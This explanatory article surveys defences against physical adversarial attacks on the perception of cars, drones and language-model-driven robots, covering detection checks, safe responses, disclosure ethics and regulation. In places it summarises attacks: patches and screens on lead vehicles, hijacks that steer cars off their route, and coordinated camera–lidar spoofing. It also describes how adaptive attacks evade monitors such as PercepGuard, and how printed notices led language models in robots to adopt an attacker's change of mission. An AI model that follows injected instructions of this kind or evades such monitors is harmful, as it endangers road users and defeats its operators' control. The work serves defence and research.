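The defended system's accuracy without a patch was 90.5 per cent, slightly better than the undefended system's, because extra views also help when nobody is attacking. The adaptive attack stopped it from recognising people in 22.1 per cent of cases, far fewer than for any filter in the comparison. Making the system mistake one person for another is harder, and the adaptive attack did so in 8.3 per cent of cases. The ideal adaptive attack needed too much memory to calculate, so Wu and colleagues designed the patch to work on average over many possible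 camera movements. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

Movement alone explains little of the benefit. Against a patch designed to work from many angles, an ordinary model that combined several random views still mistook one person for another in 76.8 per cent of cases. A model that also moved at random but remembered earlier views did so in 30.8 per cent. Learned movement lowered the error rate to 11.3 per cent, and training with noise patches lowered it to 7.2 per cent.

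The driving results are less impressive. In 360 simulated scenes, Wu and colleagues put patches on roadside billboards and scored how well a detector found and located objects. The score was 46.6 without a patch and between 30.6 and 34.2 under three attacks, none of them adaptive. Embodied Active Defense raised the score under attack to between 39.3 and 39.5, recovering roughly half of the loss. Local gradient smoothing, a much simpler method, raised it to between 36.4 and 37.8.

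The first system chose each view for its immediate benefit, so it often returned to places it had already seen. Its successor from largely the same team, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), instead learns by trial and error to plan several movements ahead. Yang and colleagues report a 95 per cent reduction in attack success across their tasks and say the defence also resists adaptive attacks.

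Both systems use a mathematical model in which the scene and its patch stay the same while the camera moves. That fits a patch on a billboard but not one on a drone that turns with the victim. Viewing angle depends on the positions of both machines, so a carrier that follows the victim's movement can cancel much of the change that the defence relies on. The carrier would have to react quickly, because the victim would get a few frames from a new angle before the carrier caught up. Tests against fixed patches can't show which side would have the advantage.

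A car also has less freedom to move than a simulated camera. One of the face-recognition attacks worked from angles of up to 15 degrees to either side. To see a display 10 metres ahead from that angle, a car would have to move 2.7 metres sideways, most of the width of a lane. Turning the camera on the spot wouldn't help, because it would still view the display from the same angle. A drone could easily move that far sideways.

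### Robots run by vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers often start from a public model and adapt it to their own robot, which helps an attacker who has only the public version. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) made seven kinds of patch for OpenVLA, a public model, using one group of simulated tasks. Under every attack, the robot completed at most 10 per cent of tasks in that group and in three others.

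Researchers are now applying all the families of defence to these robots. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that applies adversarial training to the part of the model that processes images, so that clean and attacked images have similar effects. This requires attacked training images and changes to the model before use. Zhu and colleagues' own defence, RECLAIM, leaves the model unchanged and filters its input. It looks for image regions that persistently hold the model's attention, discounting those where the arm and gripper should appear given the robot's known geometry. It then tries different local edits and favours one that reduces attention to the suspicious region and makes the model more certain of its next action. As the robot moves, RECLAIM checks whether the edit is still suitable.

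Under one attack, OpenVLA completed no tasks without a defence and succeeded in 52.9 per cent of attempts with RECLAIM. An accelerated version of PAD, an earlier masking method, reached 40.8 per cent. Across four attacks, RECLAIM's success rate ranged from 38.3 to 54.6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also report success on 95 per cent of tasks, counting a task as successful if at least one attempt succeeded. The four attacks came from earlier papers and were designed without knowledge of RECLAIM.

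RECLAIM took 549 milliseconds per control step on average, less than a quarter of PAD's time. A half-second delay may be acceptable for a robot arm at a table, but it is too long for a car in traffic. RECLAIM can also mistakenly edit the object that the robot is about to grasp, because that object attracts attention just as a patch does.

Wang and colleagues' defence uses something the attacker's pattern can't change, namely the robot's own joint sensors. From these and the known position of the camera, the software calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the model's internal features to find where the model perceives the arm, and measures the disagreement as

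$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^{2}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the visual evidence for the arm that lies in image region $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that region to the nearest region where the joint sensors place the arm. A high $D$ indicates an attack. The software then hides regions from the model one at a time, choosing those that contribute most to the disagreement, until $D$ falls below a threshold or the software reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

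The method works because the patches in the study disturbed the model's perception of the robot. Some created features like those of a second arm, and others suppressed the features of the real one. Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, one that left the robot's features intact and one that kept $D$ low. Both constraints weakened the attack, which suggests that a patch needs to disturb the model's perception of the robot to work across many tasks. However, Wang and colleagues were testing their own defence, and an attacker interested in only one task might not need that disturbance.

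Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that adds a second robotic arm to the scene. This resembles an attacker's robot of the same make standing in the victim's view. Factories often put identical arms side by side, however, which is a likely source of false alarms. The check would have little input in a car, because a forward-facing camera captures almost nothing of the car itself.

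## Checking sensors against each other and limiting the effect of errors

The last defence for robot arms compares the camera image with the arm's own joint sensors. A car or drone can make similar comparisons about the objects around it. Aliman and colleagues recommended this when they set out the scenario, suggesting that an intelligent system might need at least several types of sensor and a check for inconsistencies "at the symbolic level". Such a check compares statements that software has derived from each sensor's signal, such as "stop sign, 20 metres ahead", instead of pixels or echoes.

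Ordinary sensor fusion may average out a disagreement between camera and lidar, or follow the sensor it weights more heavily. A *consistency check* compares the two results before they are combined.

### What a check can compare

| Comparison | Example of a contradiction | When an attack causes no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Object's class and its motion | A "person" stays 10 metres ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h | Both vehicles move at walking pace |
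| Camera and lidar or radar | The camera software reports a car where the lidar measures empty road | One object misleads both sensors |
| Present and past | A vehicle vanishes without leaving the field of view | The error grows slowly, or was there from the start |
| Perceived road and map | A stop sign appears where the map has none | Roadworks are common there, so the software accepts the difference |
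| Chosen path and planned route | The car drives straight on where the route turns left | The car's estimate of its own position is also false |

These comparisons check the output, so they don't depend on whether the attacker caused the error with a sticker, a screen or a projector. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) argue in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that defences which examine the input tend to fit one kind of attack, so each new attack needs a new defence.

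### An object that moves unlike its label

Their system, PercepGuard, tests whether an object moves like the thing the detector says it is. PercepGuard takes the boxes that the tracker has linked into one track and passes them to a small neural network, which estimates the object's class from the boxes alone and never receives the pixels. It raises an alarm if

$$\arg\max_k\,L_k(b_1,\dots,b_N)\neq c,\qquad b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$$

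where $c$ is the detector's class, $b_i$ contains the position, height and width of the box in frame $i$, and $L_k$ is the network's confidence in class $k$.

The main tests used patches that made a detector label a car as a person, which could cause the car behind to brake hard on a motorway. On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5 per cent of ordinary objects. It detected more than 99 per cent of attacks that were not designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of PercepGuard also tried to make the detector's bounding boxes tall and narrow, like those around people. This reduced detection to 85.7 per cent with the largest patch.

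The adaptive attack exploited the fact that different objects' boxes can move in the same way. If two cars travel at the same speed, the front car's box hardly moves in the image, and neither does the box of a person standing in front of a stationary car. Man and colleagues also gave the network the car's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. On a simulated dataset that included both, PercepGuard detected 99.4 per cent of adaptive attacks. They credit the extra inputs with the improvement, but the figures with and without them come from different datasets, so the change of data may explain part of it. False alarms were also higher on the simulated data, at about 8 per cent.

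They then assumed that the attacker could falsify other sensors as well.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4 |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9 |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3 |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7 |

Losing the lidar made little difference, because a box that grows or shrinks already indicates relative speed. The car's own speed sensor mattered much more. According to Man and colleagues, an attacker must be within a few centimetres of the car to interfere with that sensor, so a vehicle driving ahead could not do it.

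The road test closely resembled an attack from a moving vehicle. The team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck and drove a second vehicle behind it. In other runs they used a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attack instances. In both misses the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Sunlight washed out the displays, so the team recorded in a car park and, at night, on a campus street. They analysed the recordings afterwards, and no car acted on the alarms.

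PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But this result came from videos with five frames a second, so five frames covered about one second. At 30 frames a second, objects move much less between frames, so the network may need more than five. A car at 15 metres per second travels 2.5 metres in 0.17 seconds and 15 metres in one second.

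PercepGuard did worse in a test by another group. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a competing defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard in a test with 147 attacked sequences. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. With equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences, a detector that caught 99 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of clean sequences would score about 0.97. The group had to build its own attack sequences, so the lower score may reflect the test as much as PercepGuard, but it is a reason not to treat 99 per cent detection as typical.

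PercepGuard can check only objects that the detector has found. If an attack hides a pedestrian completely, there is no track to examine.

### Checks on the whole scene

*PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), uses more evidence about each object and also considers how objects relate to one another. It estimates each object's size, position and motion in three dimensions and examines its texture. A learned model identifies behaviours such as a right turn, and fixed rules identify interactions such as one car following another. PhySense then chooses labels for all the objects together. In simplified form, it looks for the labels $c_1,\dots,c_n$ that maximise

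$$\sum_i \phi_i(c_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}\psi_{ij}(c_i,c_j)$$

The term $\phi_i$ measures how well a label fits an object's own attributes and behaviour, and $\psi_{ij}$ measures how well two labels fit the interaction between the objects. A patch may make the detector label a car as a person, but that label fits poorly with the object's four-metre length and with the lorry following it down the lane.

PhySense produces its own label, so it can correct errors as well as detect them. Yu and colleagues report that it detected over 99 per cent of attacks on recorded and simulated data and restored the right label in 98 per cent of cases on average. They got similar results in 8.6 hours of driving tests with a Tesla Model 3, apart from a slight decline when objects blocked one another. PhySense runs its stages in parallel to keep up with the vehicle's control loop. Switching it on changed the vehicle's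 path by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction, so the extra computation hardly affected the driving. Yu and colleagues also report that the method withstands adaptive attacks, though these are the designers' own tests.

An end-to-end driving model may output only a path, leaving no object labels to compare. For such systems, *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes training a classifier on images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments, so that it learns how these images normally agree. This should work well against interference with one camera. A screen on the car ahead is harder to detect because it is a real object, so both cameras record it in the right place and it moves smoothly from frame to frame.

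Software can check an object detected by lidar by examining the region behind it. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so the lidar should measure few or no points there. If an attacker injects a false car, real echoes from behind it may remain. Man and colleagues cite earlier defences based on this kind of blocking, and note that they work only on vehicles with lidar. Software can also predict a car's next position from its previous ones and reject an object that suddenly appears a few metres ahead. A removal attack leaves no false object to test, so the software must instead detect that a tracked object has disappeared when nothing was blocking the lidar's view of it.

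### Sensors that are wrong together

A second sensor helps only if the attack doesn't mislead it in the same way. Sun and colleagues cite two studies in which attacks got past this defense. Cao and colleagues (2021) used coordinated physical changes to cause camera and lidar errors that matched. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) shaped false lidar signals to fit what the camera recorded, so the signals passed the fusion software's checks. Chahe and colleagues' screen achieved a similar match more simply, by placing the false stop sign over a real sign.

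Suppose one check misses an attack with probability $m_1$ and another with probability $m_2$. The probability that both miss it is

$$P=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If each check misses 10 per cent of attacks and the misses are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 5.5 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing. Tests with ordinary faults, such as dirt on a lens, will usually suggest a low correlation. An attacker deliberately looks for the cases where both sensors fail, so the protection is weaker than those tests suggest.

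Two cameras share most of their weaknesses, since both record the same pattern. A camera and a lidar share fewer, but an object's shape affects both. PercepGuard's class and track come from the same camera, which is why the adaptive attack could alter them together. Wheel-speed sensors, motion sensors and a stored map are more independent, because a display on another vehicle cannot affect them. For example, a display could not produce the false heading reading in Khazraei and colleagues' undetected attack.

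A car must know where it is to compare the road with a map, but an attacker can falsify satellite positioning signals. Motion sensors can expose a sudden jump in position, but their own errors accumulate. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Motion sensors can therefore confirm a satellite position over a few seconds but not over a whole journey. An attacker who changes the false position slowly enough might stay within the motion sensors' margin of error. Each additional sensor makes an attack more expensive and harder to coordinate, but no combination of sensors makes one impossible.

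### How many false alarms a vehicle can tolerate

Suppose a check examines 20 frames a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of them. An hour contains 72,000 frames, so the car would have 72 false alarms an hour. If it acts only after three alarms in a row, and the errors in successive frames are independent, the rate falls to

$$72{,}000\times(0.001)^3=0.000072\ \text{per hour}$$

or about one every 14,000 hours. The three frames take 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 2.25 metres.

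That calculation is far too optimistic, because successive frames are nearly identical. An odd reflection that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 72 alarms fall into about seven groups an hour, averaging ten alarms each. About six of those groups last at least three frames, so the rule only reduces interventions from seven an hour to six, and it still delays the car's response.

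PercepGuard's 5 per cent false-alarm rate is per tracked object, not per frame, so a car that passes 200 objects in an hour would have about ten false alarms. Real attacks are presumably very rare. If one object in 100,000 carried an attack, the car would have roughly 5,000 false alarms for each genuine alarm. If it made an emergency stop at every alarm, and one needless stop in a thousand led to a rear-end collision, the defence would cause about five collisions for every attack it detected.

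A check with these error rates can still be useful if the response to a single alarm is mild. The car can slow a little or leave more room at first, and come to a full stop only if the alarm persists or several independent checks confirm it.

### Comparing the journey with the plan

All the checks so far examine objects or images, but a hijack such as JackZebra can succeed without an obvious error in any one frame. The problem is that the vehicle's journey no longer matches its purpose. Sun and colleagues conclude that defences should check consistency over long distances and combine camera images with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

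Software can check the route before and after a junction. Before the junction, it can compare the driving model's intended path with the navigation instruction. In the hijack that took two seconds, the instruction was to turn left and the model's path went straight on, so the two disagreed before the car had crossed. But the check would have had about a second to act, and it would have to allow for harmless differences, such as a swerve around a parked van. After the junction, the car's position is enough to show that it has left the route. At 10 metres per second, a car that has missed its turning is 50 metres off the route within five seconds, well beyond the usual error of satellite positioning.

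The later check is easy to build, since any navigation app already detects a missed turning. But the app then calculates a new route from the current position, which removes the evidence. A monitor for hijacking would therefore have to keep the original route and look for a reason for each departure, such as a road closure on the map or a request from the passenger. On JackZebra's longer routes, the victim went the wrong way at two or three junctions in a row. One unexplained departure may be an ordinary error, but three in a row behind the same vehicle are much more suspicious.

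Some victims have no set route. For example, Hanfeld and colleagues' drone is meant to follow a person wherever they go. Its operator could still limit it to an area or a maximum distance from the starting point.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) is designed for robots that plan with a language model, and it makes the permitted journey part of a signed order. In the paper's example, a hospital robot has a package for Station 101, but a printed notice states that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone, so a safety check would accept the new plan even though nobody with authority approved it.

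In their design, the operator digitally signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, the objects, the areas and the time limits. The language model may propose any action $a$, but the robot carries it out only if

$$S(s,a)=1\quad\text{and}\quad a\in\Pi_M(s,t)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $S$ is a safety rule that gives 1 for a safe action. $\Pi_M(s,t)$ is the set of actions that the signed mission $M$ allows in that state at time $t$. The software also labels every piece of information with its origin. The robot can use text from the camera to learn about an obstacle, but not to change its destination.

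In 240 trials, two language models adopted an attacker's change to the mission 109 times, and the authorisation check rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary, and it did not yet include a robot simulator. The perfect score is also unsurprising, since a fixed rule that rejects everything outside the mission should reject every such action if the software works correctly.

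The check depends on a correct estimate of the robot's state. If the robot mistakes one room for another, the check may allow a delivery to the wrong place. The check also can't help when the mission relies on perception for the decisive judgement. For example, following Burbano and colleagues' decoy police car would have fitted the drone's orders.

### Responding to an alarm

Detection is useful only if the machine can then do something safer. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, groups safety mechanisms into action constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover. The consistency checks are all forms of monitoring.

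*Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Anderson and Shumailov, 2021) argues that detecting an attack and responding by other means is much easier than building a learned model that withstands it. Animals become alert and change their behaviour when they sense a threat, and the paper proposes that robots should likewise switch to more cautious modes. On this view, a fragile component can be useful because its failure gives the rest of the system an early warning.

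The *Taboo Trap* detector works inside the learned model. During training, the developers choose certain internal values and train the model to avoid them. If one of these values appears later, the input is probably unlike anything in the training data, and if enough of them appear, the detector raises an alarm. Developers can choose different forbidden values for each copy of the model, just as they could give each copy its own cryptographic key. An attack that evades the alarm in one car may then trigger it in another car of the same make, so one pattern is less likely to defeat a whole fleet.

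Anderson and Shumailov also want machines to assess the behaviour of others. Prudent drivers keep away from an aggressive car, and in 1999 inventors filed a patent on automatically detecting aggression in nearby vehicles. Their article is an argument and contains no test of a complete vehicle. An attacker who drives smoothly, as JackZebra's lead car does, would show such a detector few signs of aggression.

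The mildest response is to slow down. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 23.6 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but only 7.8 metres from half that speed. Slowing down also gives the perception software more frames before the car reaches any given point. Keeping a longer gap helps too, because doubling the distance to a display reduces its area in the image to a quarter.

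Neither response ends the encounter, since a lead car can slow down too. The victim may have to get away from the other vehicle by taking another street or letting traffic come between them. Some of JackZebra's simulated hijacks ended when the vehicles became separated in traffic, which suggests that deliberate separation would work, but nobody has tested it as a defence. The manoeuvre must also come from software that doesn't rely on the affected model, because the model can't reliably steer the car away from a pattern that controls its path.

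If the alarm persists, the car can make a *minimal-risk stop*, stopping in the least dangerous way available. Anderson and Shumailov report that some countries already require an autonomous vehicle to have a *safety kernel*, a separate component that slows and stops a car that cannot reliably interpret its surroundings, without changing lane. A car that stays in its lane does not need a reliable view of the lanes on either side. They add that even staying in lane is hard, because vehicles often lose track of their lane in roadworks. The car may also stop in moving traffic.

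A human can't always take over in time. Anderson and Shumailov think safety drivers react too slowly even inside the vehicle, and that remote operators are slower still. Remote help is more realistic for a delivery robot on a pavement, which can wait. Other researchers work on ways to recover during an attack. *SpecGuard* (2024), for instance, takes account of a vehicle's specification, the formal statement of how the vehicle should behave.

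### Limits that hold against any driver

A fixed limit on motion protects the car even when no alarm sounds. Suppose a car at speed $v$ follows another at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$. The car behind reacts after a time $t_r$ and brakes at a rate $b$, which is no greater than $b_f$. The front car travels $v_f^2/2b_f$ before it stops, and the car behind travels $vt_r+v^2/2b$. If the car behind is at least as fast as the front car, it avoids a collision when the gap $d$ satisfies

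$$d\ge v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and the car behind reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the front car brakes at 8, the car behind needs a gap of 12.2 metres. If its planner may choose only actions that maintain at least this gap, the front car can't cause a collision by braking, whatever pattern its driver chooses.

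A similar limit applies to hidden road. A car can always stop within the clear distance $s$ ahead if

$$v\le -b\,t_r+\sqrt{b^2t_r^2+2bs}$$

With the same reaction time and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 20 metres of visible road from about 46 km/h, and within 10 metres from about 30 km/h. A speed limit based on visible road would have slowed openpilot when the attacker's car hid the bend in Song and colleagues' test.

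Both limits assume correct measurements. If a patch shifts the tracked position of the car ahead out of the lane, the software will calculate a safe speed for an empty road. The limits should therefore use a different source of obstacle data from the planner. For example, they could count any solid cluster of lidar points as an obstacle, which should defeat Zhu and colleagues' hovering drones. This would fail against an attack that removes the lidar echoes, and it would make the car brake for harmless objects more often.

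### When the attacker wants the victim to stop

An attacker can exploit any cautious response. For example, a defence that stops the vehicle achieves the attacker's goal when a thief wants a delivery robot to stop in an alley or a protester wants to block a street with robotaxis.

An attacker can exploit a driving planner's ordinary caution without causing any perception error. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), as summarised by Sun and colleagues, found that apparently harmless physical conditions could make a conservative planner behave so cautiously that the vehicle could not complete its journey, for example by stopping and not moving off again. Security researchers call this *denial of service*, an attack that makes a system unavailable instead of making it do something wrong. A consistency check would not detect the attack, because the sensors can all agree about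 the object that makes the planner stop. The remedy has to be in the planner's rules about what justifies a stop and for how long.

Robots that take instructions through language models have a similar problem. Chepuri and Srivastava cite attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped. Their signed mission can prevent a warning from changing the robot's destination, but a robot that ignored every unsigned warning would be dangerous, so a false warning could still stop it.

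An attacker can also slow the software down. Sun and colleagues cite work by Muller and colleagues (2025) in which projected patterns increased the time an object detector needed. Anderson and Shumailov suggest a hard limit on the time a model may spend on any input. The software can then detect when a result is late, but the vehicle still has to drive without that result.

Anderson and Shumailov worry most about attacks at scale. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, an opponent could flood an area with them and force every vulnerable machine there into its cautious mode. They call this *stress jamming* and leave it for later research. If each car responds by stopping in its lane, a few patterns could block a city's traffic without causing a collision.

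Stopping in a safe place does less damage than stopping in a lane, and driving on slowly does even less. The vehicle could also limit how long one unconfirmed alarm can keep it stopped, then move away at low speed using only the sensors that still agree. This would hinder an attacker who needs the vehicle to stay still, but it would give an attacker who wants a collision another chance, because the expired alarm may be genuine.

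## Testing, security updates, accident records and law

Technical defences help only if manufacturers install, test and update them. Alongside their 2020 scenario, Aliman and colleagues made proposals to governments and industry. They wanted institutions to recruit and support security researchers, and they wanted researchers to test attacks by one deployed machine on another. They also proposed regular security updates for AI, machines that can audit themselves after an accident, and legal minimum requirements for machines in public space.

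Researchers have since run some of these tests, and regulators have written rules for cars on updates and accident recorders. Few of the rules mention inputs designed to mislead a model, and those that do are either voluntary or apply to cars only indirectly.

### Protective and malicious research

In the 2020 paper, the malicious researchers differ from real security researchers only in their motives. Someone who wants to warn drone makers about adversarial patches has to make a patch that works, rehearse with it and measure how often it succeeds, and so does someone who wants to divert a drone. Work on defences also involves attacks, because the designer has to search for the best way around each defence.

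*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which is about AI agents that break into computers, acknowledges that the line between attack and defence research is not always clear. It recommends that researchers who improve both together make defence the explicit aim and restrict access to the attack components. It also calls for conferences and journals to require a structured assessment of possible misuse with each paper. The assessment would cover whether the work helps defenders more than attackers, what safeguards exist, whether the researchers could reverse a release, and how easily others could use the results.

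Outsiders can check whether the victim machine's owner agreed to the test, whether it took place away from traffic, and whether the researchers told the manufacturer. They can't observe motives, and stated intentions are much weaker evidence than conduct because a malicious author could state the same ones. For example, *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a study of attacks on driving software, gives enabling better defences as its justification and states that nobody should use the research for real attacks.

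Aliman and colleagues worried that talented people might join adversaries, so they recommended incentives for recruits who don't fit the usual company or university profiles. They also endorsed an earlier proposal by Aliman for a "digital security playground", where friendly hackers would attack AI systems and share their findings openly.

Researchers have responded more clearly to their request for tests of one machine against another. Hanfeld and colleagues used a patch-carrying drone and Sun and colleagues used a lead car, but these teams owned both machines or simulated them. Nassi and colleagues came closer to testing a commercial target with their projector drone.

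### Publishing an attack

Researchers who develop a working attack have to decide how much to publish. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which covers language model security, recommends releasing demonstration code when appropriate, arguing that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack while defenders are short of time. It adds that if the code is too dangerous to release, researchers should consider whether to publish the attack at all.

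Shared material also makes defences easier to compare. With a common set of attacks, readers could have told whether PercepGuard scored lower in a competing group's test because of the defence itself or because of how the group tested it.

How much published code or patterns help an attacker depends on the attack. Code that optimises a pattern for a research model saves an attacker months of work, but they still need the victim's model or a very similar one. Anyone can print a finished pattern, but it may fail on models other than the one it was made for. Attacks that need no access to the model, such as projecting pictures of real signs, are easier to copy from a description alone, so withholding code offers less protection against them.

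Some authors release part of the material. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* came with its analysis data and the source code of its demonstrations, but without exploit code, hardware configurations, or any implementation details that would make physical sensor attacks easier to reproduce. Other researchers can check the review's reasoning but can't repeat the physical attacks it covers.

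Researchers usually warn the manufacturer before they publish, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares the rules of leading security conferences. In 2025, the organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical duties. USENIX Security expected authors to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait, and warned that it might reject papers whose authors had not done so.

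Such periods suit a programming error that an engineer can correct in a few lines of code. Fixing a weakness in a perception model may require new training data, retraining and new safety tests, and the new model may be vulnerable to a slightly different pattern. If the weakness is in a lidar's hardware, the owner may have to wait for a new sensor.

It can also be hard to know whom to warn. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only open-source models, so the researchers had no evidence that any particular product was vulnerable. They still sent their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi, because these companies' systems work in a similar way to the one in the study. They included a proposed detection method, which gave the companies something to act on at once.

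Wang and colleagues did not name the commercial car that failed their test. This protects its owners from people who might copy the attack, but it also means that the owners can't find out their car has the weakness, and nobody outside the carmaker can check whether it has fixed the problem.

### Security updates and cybersecurity standards

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity conditions for vehicle approval and is in force in the EU. An authority checks both the vehicle type and the manufacturer's process for managing security. The manufacturer must assess risks, test its protections, watch for attacks after sale, and respond within a reasonable time to vulnerabilities that require it. It must also report to the authority at least once a year. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, governs how manufacturers deliver software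 updates safely and track which version each vehicle runs.

These rules partly meet Aliman and colleagues' call for regular AI security patches. They require manufacturers to respond to known weaknesses, but they set no schedule for AI updates and don't require cooperation with outside researchers on physical adversarial attacks.

Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including forged messages from other vehicles, false satellite positioning signals and tampering with a sensor, for example with a magnet. It doesn't name a misleading pattern on another road user's vehicle. The regulation also defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and a camera that takes an accurate picture of a screen showing an adversarial pattern is working as designed. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so an authority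 could ask about adversarial patterns, but a manufacturer could argue that the regulation doesn't cover them.

Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, to organise this work. Engineers list what could go wrong, trace the ways an attacker could cause it, and rate each by its harm and feasibility. One of the standard's methods bases feasibility on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and window of opportunity that the attack requires. An attacker's vehicle can lengthen the window of opportunity. A manufacturer that rated a hostile sticker as impractical because a car passes it in three seconds should repeat the assessment for a screen on a vehicle that stays ahead of the car for two minutes.

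ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is about the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by hardware faults, systematic errors or inadequate outputs of the AI. A detector that misses a car because of a painted pattern has produced an inadequate output. But the safety team may see the attacker as a security problem, while the security team may see the detector's weakness as a safety problem. Because a physical adversarial attack involves both safety and security, the manufacturer needs to decide who is responsible for dealing with it.

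The single-robot threat model by Nagaraja and colleagues combines the two in one analysis. It draws on public catalogues of known attacks, including MITRE ATLAS, which lists crafted adversarial data. A manufacturer would still have to add a hostile machine to the model.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, the article's term for inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article doesn't distinguish between digital images and physical objects, so a patch on a drone could qualify. It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks, and developers could meet its requirements with several of the defences from the earlier sections.

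The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation.

Even after those dates, most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to cars, because they fall under *type approval* legislation, which requires an authority to approve a vehicle model before sale. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Drones covered by EU aviation law are treated similarly.

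Such requirements could appear, for example, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission adopted it two years before the AI Act became law but has amended it since. Manufacturers therefore can't assume either that Article 15 applies to their cars or that similar requirements never will.

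### New rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle that one member approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The rules don't cover systems that assist a human driver, which include most of the commercial products that researchers have attacked.

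The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers of automated vehicles will have to run an audited safety management system, test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor their performance after sale. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicles must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

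That standard could matter more for physical adversarial attacks than a clause about cybersecurity. A competent driver doesn't mistake a car with a strange screen on its back for empty road, so an automated car that does so falls below the standard, whoever put the screen there. If a hostile driver cuts in so closely that no human could avoid a crash, the automated car has not failed the standard. Studies of hostile driving have struggled to draw this distinction between a software flaw and an unavoidable crash. But the standard protects road users only if the tests include hostile situations, and ordinary test drives are very unlikely to produce one. Regulators may have another chance to add such situations, because a working group has requested authority to draft amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle rules.

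The vote doesn't change American law by itself. US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. States decide who may test or operate driverless cars on their roads, and California, for example, issues permits for both. In voluntary cybersecurity guidance published in 2022, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, advised manufacturers to consider altered road signs, lidar spoofing and stimuli that trigger machine-learning errors. This guidance addresses the threat more directly than anything in Regulation 155.

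Aliman and colleagues wanted minimum requirements for every intelligent machine in public space. The UN rules apply only to road vehicles, so they do not cover a delivery robot on a pavement or a drone that follows its owner.

### What an accident recorder stores

Regulators have chosen to have vehicles record data and people analyse it. This is simpler than what Aliman and colleagues hoped for, which was a machine that could examine its own accident by working out what would have happened under different conditions. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, states that the data recorders are meant to help assess safety performance and the causes of incidents. The recorders must keep data for a set period, give authorised investigators access and prevent tampering.

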